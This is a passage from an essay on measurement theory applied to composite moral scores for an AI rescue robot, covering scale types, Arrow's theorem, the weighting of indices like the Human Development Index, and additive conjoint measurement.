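| Order only, not comparable between components | Any order-preserving change, different for each component | Ranking by one component, with the others breaking ties | No |
| Order only, with grades that mean the same on every component | One order-preserving change for all components | Comparing the lowest ratings | No |
| Interval scales with separate units | A separate factor and constant for each component | Ranking by one component, with the others breaking ties | No |
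| Interval scales with a common unit | One factor for all, a separate constant for each | Weighted arithmetic mean | Yes |
| Ratio scales with separate units | A separate factor for each, no constants | Weighted geometric mean | No |

The second row fits the ADC model's verbal rule that one negative component makes the whole judgment negative. The lowest rating is 3 in Scenario 2 and 4 in Scenario 3. If the programmer recodes all three components as described above, these become 4.6 and 4.8, and Scenario 3 still scores higher. Recoding only outcomes produces a tie at 4. So even this cautious rule assumes that a 4 for character and a 4 for outcomes represent the same degree of goodness.

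Interval scales for all three components are not enough for adding, as the third row shows. Gambles could give outcomes an interval scale, and some other procedure might do the same for character, but each scale would have its own unit. Somebody would still have to say how much better an outcome must be to make up for one step down in character. That is the exchange rate, so finding a common unit and finding the right weights are the same task. Chemistry provides an exchange rate between phosphorus and nitrogen because both have the same effect on plants, but character and outcomes have no known common effect. An exchange rate could also come from an additive representation, meaning a set of numbers whose sum reproduces an ordering that somebody already accepts, or from a normalisation that rescales moral theories by rule, but the grades themselves include neither.

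The geometric mean seems to avoid this problem, since its weights do not depend on units. If character has a weight of 0.6 and outcomes a weight of 0.2, it takes a gain of about three per cent in outcomes to offset a loss of one per cent in character, whatever the units. The geometric mean also penalises a low score on one component more heavily than the arithmetic mean does. Welsch points out that under an arithmetic mean a finite improvement in one pollutant can cancel any deterioration in another, and he regards the geometric mean as more prudent. With equal weights, the well-meant atrocity with ratings of 5, 1 and 5 has the same arithmetic mean as Scenario 1, 3.67, but a lower geometric mean, 2.92 against 3.63.

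But the 2.92 depends on where the scale starts. If the grades run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the atrocity scores zero, and so does every other act with the lowest grade for the deed, whether it kills one person or a thousand. Moving the zero can also change the ranking of the rescue scenarios. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the geometric mean puts Scenario 2 ahead by 4.32 to 4.18. If the programmer instead enters outcomes as the percentage of victims saved, which changes both the zero and the unit, Scenario 3 leads by 7.61 to 7.58. Saving nobody is a natural zero for outcomes, but it is hard to say what zero courage or zero respect for consent would be.

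Combining components measured on different types of scale is worse still. Welsch's example is an index of water quality that combines temperature in degrees Celsius, an interval scale, with the mass of pollutants, a ratio scale. If the two are re-scored separately, the only continuous ranking that stays the same is one based on just one of them. A composite moral score may well have the same problem, with lives saved on a ratio scale and character on an ordinal one at best.

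A programmer could avoid all these difficulties by counting things. Counts have no arbitrary unit or zero, so Suppes and Zinnes put them in a separate class, the absolute scale. Suppose the programmer subtracts the number of rules broken from the number of people saved. No re-scoring of a count is permissible, so every statement about the result passes the test of invariance. Yet the formula lets one life saved cancel one broken rule, whether the violation is a murder or a white lie. Welsch warns that "meaningful" is a purely technical term in this literature. A ranking that passes the test doesn't depend on arbitrary features of the scales, but the way it weighs lives against broken rules may or may not be sensible.

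### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits how well any rule can combine three ordinal rankings, so replacing sums and products with a cleverer rule may not help. Arrow studied how a society can turn its members' rankings into one overall ranking. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that scientists who compare theories by accuracy, simplicity and scope face a problem of the same form, with criteria in place of voters. Rules, character and outcomes can be treated as criteria in the same way.

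Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all four of the following conditions. The rule must produce an overall ranking however the separate criteria rank the options (unrestricted domain). If every criterion puts x above y, the overall ranking must too (weak Pareto). The overall order of x and y may depend only on how each criterion orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single criterion may determine the overall order every time it ranks one option above another (non-dictatorship).

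Combining the components by majority vote can fail to produce an overall ranking. Suppose three actions rank X, Y, Z from best to worst on character, Y, Z, X on the deed, and Z, X, Y on outcomes. Then X ranks above Y on two of the three components, Y ranks above Z on two, and Z ranks above X on two, so the majority rankings form a cycle.

Lexical priority avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving up the non-dictatorship condition. Okasha considers this for science, where a strict empiricist might rank theories first by their fit with the data. He objects that data contain noise, so a theory that fits slightly better may do so by chance. The same objection applies to a robot that ranks actions first by a language model's rating of the deed. If the model rates one deed at 4.01 and another at 4.00, the robot would act on that difference, however many lives were lost as a result.

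Adding up rank positions violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. Suppose each option gets a point for every rival it beats on a component and half a point for every tie. Scenarios 2 and 3 then tie at 1.5 points each, because Scenario 2 leads on character, Scenario 3 leads on outcomes, and their deed ratings are equal. Now suppose there is a fourth course, in which the robot obeys but carelessly injures a victim on the way out, and it ranks between the other two on character, last on outcomes and level on the deed. Scenario 2 now has 4 points and Scenario 3 has 3, so adding a course that no sensible programmer would choose has broken the tie between two better ones.

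A weighted sum of ratings does not have this defect, because it compares two options by their own ratings alone. But it violates Arrow's independence condition in another way. Okasha explains that the condition requires a comparison to depend only on the two options being compared, and only on their order on each criterion. A weighted sum meets the first demand but not the second, because it also uses the sizes of the gaps between ratings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that information beyond order can make a reasonable rule possible again, but that gap sizes do not help without some comparison between persons, or here between components. Okasha mentions an exception from later work by the economists Tsui and Weymark, who showed that separate ratio scales are enough if no rating is negative. Both results match the table, where interval scales with separate units allow no more than order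 alone does, while ratio scales with separate units allow a geometric mean.

Okasha illustrates richer input with the Bayesian method of ranking scientific hypotheses, which multiplies the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The method satisfies weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and the requirement to ignore other options, because probabilities give far more information than a ranking does. On both criteria, 0 means impossible and 1 means certain. Nobody has proposed fixed points like these for both character and outcomes.

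Giving up unrestricted domain may be a smaller loss than it seems. Michael Morreau, one of two critics Okasha later replied to, objected that a fixed criterion can rank fixed options in only a few ways, whereas voters can change their minds about any pair of candidates. In the rescue example, Scenario 3 saves four people and Scenario 2 saves two, so a criterion that counts survivors could never rank Scenario 2 above Scenario 3. A rule for choosing among these scenarios does not have to handle rankings that cannot occur, and Arrow's proof does not work without that variety of rankings.

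This is a good reply for a single decision. It is weaker for a program that must use one rule in every building it enters, because the option that saves the most people may respect consent in one case and violate it in the next. Over many cases the components can rank the options in many ways, and a variant of Arrow's theorem requires only enough of this variety, not every conceivable ranking. If two ratings nearly always agree, as the language models' ratings for justice and virtue did on the Reddit dilemmas, some combinations of rankings will be rare, though a rescue robot may face them in its hardest decisions.

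The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists can weigh the same criteria differently without any of them being irrational, so there are too many acceptable rules for choosing theories. Arrow's theorem seems to imply that there are none. Okasha points out that comparable ratings remove Arrow's problem but bring back Kuhn's, because a great many weighted sums then satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. The conditions can rule out an unreasonable method of combining rules, character and outcomes, but weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 both satisfy them.

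### Grades of 0, 1 and 2

One way to make ratings comparable is to use the same vocabulary for every criterion. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes this for science. A theory receives a verdict from a shared list on each criterion, and each verdict has a score that can be added to a total. The paper presents the method as a way to avoid Arrow's result. The soundness of the total then depends largely on whether the verdicts have the right scores.

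*EEFA*, the framework for scoring AI agents, uses a shared vocabulary of this kind. It scores principles of AI ethics rather than moral theories, but adding its scores raises the same question. Raters grade an agent 0, 1 or 2 on four or five sub-criteria in each of five dimensions. A 0 means that the expected behaviour is absent or contradicted, a 1 that it is partial, inconsistent or ambiguous, and a 2 that it is clear and consistent. *EEFA* sums the grades within each dimension and rescales the total to run from 0 to 10. In the overall score, preserving human autonomy and avoiding harm each have a weight of 25 per cent, transparency 20 per cent, and privacy and accountability 15 per cent each.

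The paper calls the three grades an ordinal scale and then adds them. Suppose one agent reliably refuses harmful requests and recognises indirect harms, but ignores whether its actions are irreversible or proportionate. Its grades for harm avoidance are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Another agent partly complies on all four criteria and gets 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both score 5 out of 10. If partial compliance is worth 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 2, the second agent should score 7.5, and if it is worth 0.5, the agent should score 2.5. All three codings preserve the order of the grades, so the agents tie only because partial compliance is coded as 1.

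The formula also sets how much a grade on one dimension counts relative to a grade on another. One grade on a harm sub-criterion adds 0.31 to the overall score, and one grade on a privacy sub-criterion adds 0.19. An agent that drops from 2 to 0 on refusing directly harmful requests loses 0.625, but it can more than offset this by going from 0 to 2 on two privacy sub-criteria, which adds 0.75. The paper describes its weights as a principled design choice rather than an established standard, and it reports no empirical results. It proposes several tests. Two trained raters would grade the same benchmarks independently, with a target of 0.70 for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, and a sensitivity analysis would follow. Even perfect agreement between the raters would not show whether a 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2.

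Defenders of such scores can reply that graded categories are often nearly evenly spaced, and that small irregularities rarely matter. Stevens himself observed that most scales widely used by psychologists were ordinal, and that averages on them are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. He thought a ban on averaging would probably serve no good purpose, since the practice often led to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complaining that software designers were reviving Stevens's classification without answering old criticisms of it. Marcus-Roberts and Roberts (1987) take an intermediate position in *Meaningless Statistics*. According to *Measured Inference*, they let researchers calculate any statistic, but hold that only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. On that view, anyone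 may average an AI agent's grades, but must still justify the claim that one agent is ethically better than another because its average is higher.

In the rescue example, the defence that the scale points are roughly evenly spaced is stronger than the recoding suggests. At equal weights, Scenario 2 overtakes Scenario 3 only if the two steps from 3 to 5 on outcomes add up to less than the single step from 4 to 5 on character. If every step is within a third of one point, the two outcome steps total at least 1.33 and the character step is at most 1.33, so Scenario 2 can at best tie. The recoding needed steps of 0.2 to reverse the order. In a longer list, such as the 21 sub-criteria of *EEFA*, irregularities may also partly cancel out if they go in different directions, but not if raters habitually give a 1 to behaviour that is barely better than a 0.

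Showing that the scores are evenly spaced would require judgments about the gaps between them. Stevens required an interval scale to rest on some procedure for deciding when two differences are equal. Raters could compare pairs of agents and judge whether the improvement from 0 to 1 on asking for confirmation is as large as the improvement from 1 to 2. Their answers would also have to be consistent. If both steps on asking for confirmation seem larger than the corresponding steps on keeping logs, the whole improvement from 0 to 2 must seem larger too. If raters often violated this condition, the numbers would have no stable gaps to represent.

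Even a perfect result would establish only that each list of grades is an interval scale, with equal steps in its own unit. It would not establish that a step in privacy is worth a step in harm avoidance, just as the even markings on a thermometer and a ruler do not establish how many centimetres equal a degree. The rescue calculation above relied on the assumption that one point of character and one point of outcome are about the same size. To support that assumption, raters would have to compare gains on one component with losses on another, and their answers would be evidence about the weights.

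## What the weights stand for: lessons from composite indices

A component's weight means nothing until somebody fixes the scales, because multiplying the component's ratings by k and dividing its weight by k leaves every score unchanged. The weight of 0.4 that Pflanzer and colleagues give outcomes therefore does not, by itself, mean that outcomes count for 40 per cent of the verdict.

The published ratings for the rescue give 3 for saving two of the four victims and 5 for saving all four, so one point represents one life saved. Suppose the programmer wants the scale to cover larger disasters too, so that 5 means forty people are saved and 1 means nobody survives. Saving two people now rates 1.2 and saving four rates 1.4. Under the published weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Scenario 2, in which the robot obeys, now scores 3.18 and Scenario 3, in which it searches on, scores 2.96. On the old scale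 Scenario 3 scored higher, by 4.4 to 3.9. To restore the old trade-off, the programmer must multiply the outcome weight by ten, which gives weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 4, or about 0.065, 0.065 and 0.87 once they are scaled to sum to one. A designer could therefore describe the same robot as giving outcomes 40 per cent or 87 per cent of the weight, depending on the rating scale.

Economists and statisticians have argued for decades about how to weight composite indices, which combine several indicators in one number. The components of these indices at least come in known units. In *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a 2025 policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Shaun Da Costa compares two people. A earns 50,000 euros and has a health score of 70 out of 100, while B earns 40,000 euros and has a health score of 100. Da Costa puts income and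 health on a common scale by the min-max method, which subtracts the lowest possible value and divides by the range. If incomes run from 0 to 100,000 euros and the two weights are equal, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, and one point of health is worth 1,000 euros. If an analyst kept the weights equal but took incomes to run from 30,000 to 60,000 euros, one point of health would be worth 300 euros and A would score higher, at 0.68 to B's 0.67.

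Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, give the general rule for trade-offs in a weighted sum. The amount of one good that makes up for a unit of another is the ratio of their weights multiplied by the ratio of the slopes of their scales. A scale's slope is how fast the rescaled number rises with the raw quantity. The weights alone give the exchange rate only if the slopes are equal. Character has no raw quantity like euros, so the descriptions of the lowest and highest grades have to fix its scale. With the same wA, ordinary kindness adds less to the score if a 5 requires heroic self-sacrifice than if it requires only good manners.

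A programmer could try to avoid writing such descriptions by taking the bounds from the options at hand, but the exchange rate would then depend on which options are listed. In the rescue, character runs from 4 to 5 and outcomes from 3 to 5, so after min-max rescaling with equal weights, one point of character is worth two points of outcomes. With weights of 0.45 for character, 0.2 for the deed and 0.35 for outcomes, Scenario 2 scores higher than Scenario 3. If a fourth option is added, in which the robot callously leaves and everybody dies, and it is rated 1 for both character and outcomes, both ranges become 1 to 5. Scenario 3 then scores higher than Scenario 2, even though nobody would consider the fourth option. Fixed bounds prevent this reversal, but somebody has to choose them.

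### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index (HDI), published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) since 1990, is probably the best-known case of such choices going wrong. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person, weighted one third each. In the 2010 edition, the scale for life expectancy ran from 20 to 83.2 years and the scale for income from $163 to $108,211. Education combined adults' average years of schooling, on a scale from 0 to 13.2, with the years children can expect, from 0 to 20.6. The index used the logarithm of income, so doubling income counted the same at any level.

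Earlier editions used the arithmetic mean of the three components. In 2010 UNDP switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that a high figure on one component would not fully make up for a low figure on another.

Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy under the new formula, leaving the index unchanged. In the richest countries it was about $9,000 per person per year. In Liberia it was $5.51, and in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, it was $0.51. A policy that raised annual income per person in Zimbabwe by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by one year would therefore have raised the country's index. The richest country's income was 460 times Zimbabwe's, but the value the formula implied for a year of life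 there was more than 17,000 times as high.

The formula shows where the 51 cents came from. With equal weights, a geometric mean stays the same if one component rises by the same proportion as another falls. For income y and life expectancy L, losing a year lowers the health component by a proportion of about 1/(L − 20), and an extra dollar raises the income component by a proportion of about 1/(y × ln(y/163)). Dividing the first by the second gives

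Value of one year of life = y × ln(y/163) / (L − 20)

For Zimbabwe, with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, the formula gives 176 × 0.0767 / 27, or about $0.50. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the lower bound that the income component was almost zero, so a few more cents raised it by a large proportion. For a country with an income of $80,000 and a life expectancy of 78, the formula gives about $8,500. These results depend heavily on the lower bounds but not on the upper bounds, which cancel out.

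With an arithmetic mean and the same bounds, a year of life would be worth about a tenth of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. Ravallion, too, attributes the fall in poor countries mainly to the geometric mean. The switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. According to the abstract of *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012), the new index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

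UNDP's Human Development Index implicitly valued a year of a Zimbabwean's life at 51 cents, though nobody at UNDP chose that figure. It resulted from three choices that each sound reasonable on their own: equal weights, a lower bound for income, and a formula meant to stop high income from masking poor health.

A composite moral score could go wrong in the same way. Under a geometric mean, one point of character is worth roughly (wA/wC) × (C/A) points of outcomes. With equal weights, it is worth a fifth of a point when character rates 5 and outcomes rate 1, and five points when the ratings are reversed. A programmer who chooses the geometric mean so that good results cannot easily excuse a wicked deed also adopts these exchange rates, probably without examining them.

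Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the index in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that it measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that its trade-offs are not the "values" of anything. In his view, the large sums for rich countries show only that more income adds little to people's capabilities there. He also thought that critics should judge the method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that Rodríguez contradicts himself by treating the trade-offs as irrelevant while agreeing that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant.

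Ravallion seems to have the stronger argument. If the index measures capabilities, its exchange rates between money and years of life are claims about how much each adds to capabilities, which can be false. The formula implies that an extra 52 cents a year adds as much to what a Zimbabwean can do as another year of life, which is very hard to believe. Rodríguez's explanation accounts for the high figures in rich countries but not the low ones in poor countries.

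Sensible trade-offs may still produce strange rankings. Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with an index of a type developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. The paper traces each fault to an assumption in the index concerned and builds a new index without either assumption. Somebody testing moral weights could face the same conflict if the benefit they require to offset a broken promise looks right but the actions that score highest look wrong.

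Ravallion (2012), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, uses the term "mashup indices" for indices whose design has little basis in theory or established practice. He doubts that they add much to a "dashboard" that shows the components separately. The producer of a mashup index is largely free to make the many choices in its design. A composite moral score fits the description well, since its designer picks the codings, the scales, the weights and the rule of combination. A dashboard would suit a human overseer, who could think about ratings of 4, 4 and 5, but it would not help a robot that has to choose by itself, unless one option is best on every component.

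### Stated weight and actual influence

Even when everyone knows the scales, a component can affect the results far more or less than its weight suggests. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three ratings are unrelated but the variance across staff is seven times as large for publications as for each of the others, publications account for 78 per cent of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for about 11 per cent each.

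The dean could rescale the ratings to have equal variance, but correlation between them would cause a similar problem. Suppose that good teachers tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7, and that publications are unrelated to either. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but 0.23 for publications. Researchers could reasonably complain that the dean cares about teaching nearly three times as much as about research, although her formula gives each a weight of one third.

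To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues use what they call the main effect. It is the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a component fixed:

S = variance of the average score for each value of the component / variance of all scores

When a component is linearly related to the total, S is the squared correlation from the dean's example. Main effects can sum to more than one because correlated components share their influence.

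The 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement* shows the gap between weights and influence. The table gives the developers' stated weights and the main effects that Paruolo and colleagues estimated.

| Component | Stated weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Opinion of employers | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Ratio of teachers to students | 0.20 | 0.21 |
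| Citations per faculty member | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In a university ranking, the opinion of employers has half the weight of the teacher-student ratio but more than twice the influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 0.11 to 0.33, yet fixing any one of the four indicators would have removed, on average, around 80% of the variance in scores. Countries where people live long also tend to have high literacy, school enrolment and income, so each indicator ranks them in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In an index of sustainable societies, some components were negatively correlated, and two with the same weight of two sevenths had very different influence as a result. Fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance, and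 fixing the other less than a tenth.

The rescue robot is a more extreme case. The deed rates 4 in all three scenarios, so its main effect is zero, and raising its weight from 0.3 to 0.9 would change no ranking as long as the other two weights kept their ratio. Under the published weights, the two scenarios rated 3 for outcomes have an average score of 3.75, and the one rated 5 scores 4.4. This difference accounts for 86 per cent of the variance in the scores. The two scenarios rated 4 for character average 4.0, and the one rated 5 scores 3.9, which accounts for 2 per cent. The stated weights for character, deed and outcomes are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but the main effects are 0.02, 0 and 0.86.

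None of this makes the weights wrong. Someone choosing between two jobs with the same salary will not decide by salary, however much money matters to them. In a different building, the robot might have one option that respects consent and one that doesn't, and the deed would then affect the result. The main effect depends on which options are available, while the exchange rate is supposed to hold whatever the options are.

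Influence matters more when a developer describes a system to the public. A company might say that rules make up 30 per cent of its robot's judgments, even though the program that rates deeds gives nearly everything a 4. Rules would then barely change the total from case to case, and users would have good reason to feel misled. Calculating main effects over a large set of realistic cases would reveal this problem. It would also show whether two overlapping ratings, such as those for justice and virtue in the study of Reddit dilemmas, together dominate the total.

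Adjusting moral weights until influence matched the stated percentages would be a mistake, though. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would produce this match in five indices, measuring influence by squared correlations. In four of the five, at least one weight had to be negative. In a moral score, a negative weight on character would mean the robot scores higher for acting worse.

### Who or what sets the weights

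Decancq and Lugo sort methods of choosing weights by whether they rely on data, value judgments or both. They see a dilemma in choosing between data and value judgments. David Hume argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, so data alone cannot tell us how much a good life depends on health. But weights that rest on value judgments raise the question of whose judgments they are, and people will have their lives rated by values they don't share.

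Equal weights are the most common choice. UNDP justifies them on the grounds that all three dimensions of the HDI are equally important, while other researchers use them because they know of no better basis. Decancq and Lugo quote Chowdhury and Squire, who call equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". But when Chowdhury and Squire surveyed development researchers around the world about the HDI, the average answer did not differ significantly from equal weights.

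In a moral score, the effect of equal weights also depends on how the designer divides up morality. If the designer splits rules into two components, one for consent and one for obedience, equal weighting gives rules half of the total weight instead of a third. Choosing equal weights doesn't show which division is right, so the weights need a further argument to justify them.

Statistical methods look more objective. The most common, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of components that varies most across the data, and gives low weights to components that correlate little with the rest. Decancq and Lugo cite the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) for the point that correlations do not necessarily represent the indicators' real influence on well-being. They also mention the objection that the reason for using several dimensions is that they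 are not strongly related.

Principal component analysis can produce absurd weights in ethics. Applied to the three rescue scenarios, it weights character, deed and outcomes in the proportion −0.3 to 0 to 1. The deed gets no weight because its score is the same in all three scenarios, and character gets a negative weight because the robot's character rates highest in a scenario with a poor outcome. Three options are too few for this analysis, but with more data the method would still base the weights on how the scores vary. Even showing that the weights had been miscalculated would be no evidence about how much character matters.

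Another data-driven method gives each country the weights most favourable to it, with the aim of not judging countries by other people's priorities. Its supporters usually set minimum weights so that no country is scored only on its best dimension. Applied to acts, the method is of little use for telling right from wrong, because it judges each act by the standard that suits it best. Without minimum weights, Scenario 2 would get 5 with all the weight on character, Scenario 3 would get 5 with all the weight on outcomes, and the well-meant atrocity, with ratings of 5, 1 and 5, would also get 5.

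Experts can set weights in two main ways. In budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the components. An index of active citizenship used the median of 27 experts' allocations. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare components two at a time and judge which is more important and by how much.

Both methods collect judgements of importance in general, but a weighted sum requires exchange rates between definite amounts. Most people would call health more important than income, but few would turn down a doubled salary to avoid a cold. An expert who gives outcomes 40 points out of 100 without knowing what scores of 1 and 5 stand for has not yet supplied such a rate. Expertise in ethics is also harder to test than expertise in engineering. If an engineer gives too little weight to corrosion, a bridge collapse may reveal the error, but it is hard to think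 of an event that would prove an ethicist's weight for character too low. Experts can criticise each other's reasons, which provides some accountability, but it comes from the reasons and not from the points they allocate.

Some economists derive weights from what people pay. Workers who accept a more dangerous job for higher wages reveal something about how they trade money against the risk of death, and EU regulators use such figures to weigh the costs and benefits of restricting chemicals. Prices could help with parts of the outcome rating, such as weighing injuries against property damage, but they cannot set wA because there is no market for good character. Decancq and Lugo also report James Foster and Amartya Sen's objection that prices are not made for comparing well-being.

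The remaining option is to ask the public. According to the Joint Research Centre's brief, researchers have recently used choice experiments, in which respondents choose between hypothetical options, to find weights for the HDI, and have usually found that people do not weight its dimensions equally. Da Costa objects that most such studies change only the weights and leave the rest of the formula alone, so the index may still not reflect the trade-offs people want. One exception he mentions is a proposal by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, in which people first rate their lives on several dimensions from 0 to 100 and then choose between improvements in them. Because the same person supplies the ratings and the trade-offs, the weights belong to a known scale. However, different people use that scale differently, and one person may use it differently from year to year.

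Survey answers have a more basic weakness. Da Costa describes evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, especially about unfamiliar choices, and that question wording or order affects their answers. Few people have ever had to decide how many lives would justify a robot's disobedience, so their first answers may not be worth much.

Still, if a designer claims that an index's weights represent what the public thinks, a survey can show that the claim is wrong, even though it can't show that the public is right. But the OECD's Better Life Index lets visitors to its website weight eleven dimensions of well-being as they please, so a survey couldn't show that a visitor who gives all the weight to income has made a mistake.

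Decancq and Lugo conclude that the final test of any weighting scheme is whether its trade-offs are reasonable, and that researchers have to rely on common sense while no accepted theory settles the matter. The rescue robot's weights can be tested this way by converting them into lives. With one point of outcomes worth one life, the published weights of 0.3 for character and 0.4 for outcomes make a point of character worth three quarters of a life. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 make it worth three lives. The robot loses one point of character when it disobeys an order, so a person can test the weights by asking how many additional survivors would be just enough to justify the disobedience.

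Somebody who answers "one" has a reason to reject both sets of weights, which they could hardly have found by looking at the percentages alone. If they answer "one" when four people are in danger and "ten" when four hundred are, no fixed weight can represent their view on a scale that counts every life equally. They would have to change the scale or give up the weighted sum.

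## When a weighted sum records an ordering that is already there

A weighted sum can still represent someone who requires more extra survivors to justify the same act of disobedience in a larger disaster, provided that an analyst builds the outcome scale from that person's answers. Usually, a programmer picks ratings and weights and computes a ranking from them. In additive conjoint measurement, the analyst instead starts with a ranking of whole options and derives the numbers from it. If the ranking meets certain conditions, it determines both the component scales and the exchange rates between them. The weights can then be wrong, because a programmer who enters different ones misrepresents the ranking.

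The economist Gérard Debreu proved one version of this result in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found another independently in 1964, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave a full treatment in a 1971 textbook.

Their work answers the member of the British Association's committee who asked what adding sensations would mean. We can add lengths by laying rods end to end, so a rod that matches seven copies of a standard rod is seven units long. We have no similar way to combine two acts of kindness. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describe how conjoint measurement instead uses a step on one component to measure steps on another. If the same improvement in character makes up for a fall from four survivors to three and for a fall from three to two, those two falls are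 equally bad.

### What the ordering has to be like

Write (a, p) for an option with level a of rule-keeping and level p of outcome. The sign ≽ means "at least as good as", and ~ means "exactly as good as". An additive representation gives each level of rule-keeping a number f and each outcome a number g, such that

(a, p) ≽ (b, q) exactly when f(a) + g(p) ≥ f(b) + g(q)

Character would add a third number to each side. These numbers already include the weights, since f(a) is the deed rating multiplied by its weight.

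The ordering must be complete and transitive, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and each component must affect how at least some options are ranked. The ordering must also meet the following conditions.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A feature that two options share does not affect which is better | If (a, p) ≽ (b, p), then (a, q) ≽ (b, q), and likewise with the components swapped |
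| Double cancellation | Two trade-offs that share a middle step combine into one larger trade-off | If (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q), then (a, r) ≽ (c, p) |
| Restricted solvability | If one level is too good for an exact match and another too bad, some level matches exactly | If (a, q) ≽ x ≽ (b, q), then (c, q) ~ x for some c |
| Archimedean condition | Enough steps of equal value will cover any gap | If q is better than p, and (a₁, p) ~ (a₀, q), (a₂, p) ~ (a₁, q) and so on without end, no level b is better than every aₙ |

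Lexical priority violates the Archimedean condition, because no number of extra survivors ever makes up for one broken rule.

Independence is easy to violate. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so neither wine is better with every food. Courage may be similar. It makes a rescuer better, but many people would say it makes a murderer worse. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision analysts blame such failures on badly chosen components. A programmer who agreed could rate "courage in a good cause" instead of courage, but the character rating would then depend on the deed, and the score might count the same fact twice.

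The basic theorem assumes that every component is solvable, which requires finely graded levels. A rule that only permits or forbids does not have them. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* studies the case in which at least two components are solvable but others may not be. A composite score could therefore include a yes-or-no rule if outcomes and character were both finely graded.

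### Nine rescues, two rankings

Double cancellation is the least obvious condition, so here is one ranking that satisfies it and one that doesn't. Suppose the robot can keep the rule about consent, bend it by asking the victim without waiting for an answer, or break it by overriding a refusal. In each case it saves two, three or four people. Ana and Ben each rank the nine combinations from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

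| | Ana: 2 saved | Ana: 3 saved | Ana: 4 saved | Ben: 2 saved | Ben: 3 saved | Ben: 4 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule kept | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Rule bent | 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Rule broken | 9 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Ana's and Ben's rankings differ only in the position of breaking the rule and saving all four, which Ana ranks fourth and Ben ranks sixth. Both rankings satisfy independence, because Ana and Ben each prefer keeping the rule to bending it and bending it to breaking it, whatever the number of survivors, and prefer more survivors whatever happens to the rule.

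Both also agree on two trade-offs. They would rather break the rule and save three than bend it and save two, and they would rather bend it and save four than keep it and save three. If a sum represents their rankings, then

f(broken) + g(3) > f(bent) + g(2)

f(bent) + g(4) > f(kept) + g(3)

Adding the two lines and cancelling f(bent) and g(3), which appear on both sides, gives

f(broken) + g(4) > f(kept) + g(2)

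So breaking the rule and saving four must rank above keeping it and saving two. Ana ranks them that way, in fourth and sixth place. Ben ranks them sixth and fifth, so no choice of ratings and weights can reproduce his ranking as a sum. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) points out that every additive representation requires this condition, and applies it to people who care about somebody else's interests as well as their own.

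Ben could coherently think that full consent matters most when a rescue goes badly, since little else then counts in the robot's favor. An additive score can't represent that view, because it adds the same amount for full consent however many people survive.

Ana's ranking does fit a sum in which keeping, bending and breaking the rule score 2, 1 and 0 points, and two, three and four survivors score 0, 1.5 and 3. From her first choice to her last, the totals are 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.

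With three components, the theorem does not require a separate assumption of double cancellation, provided that every component is finely graded. But independence must also hold for pairs of components, so the trade-off between consent and survivors must not depend on whether the robot obeyed its orders.

### How much the ordering settles

When all the conditions hold, the scales are unique apart from a shared unit and separate zero points. If f and g represent an ordering, any other pair of scales that represents it as a sum has the form

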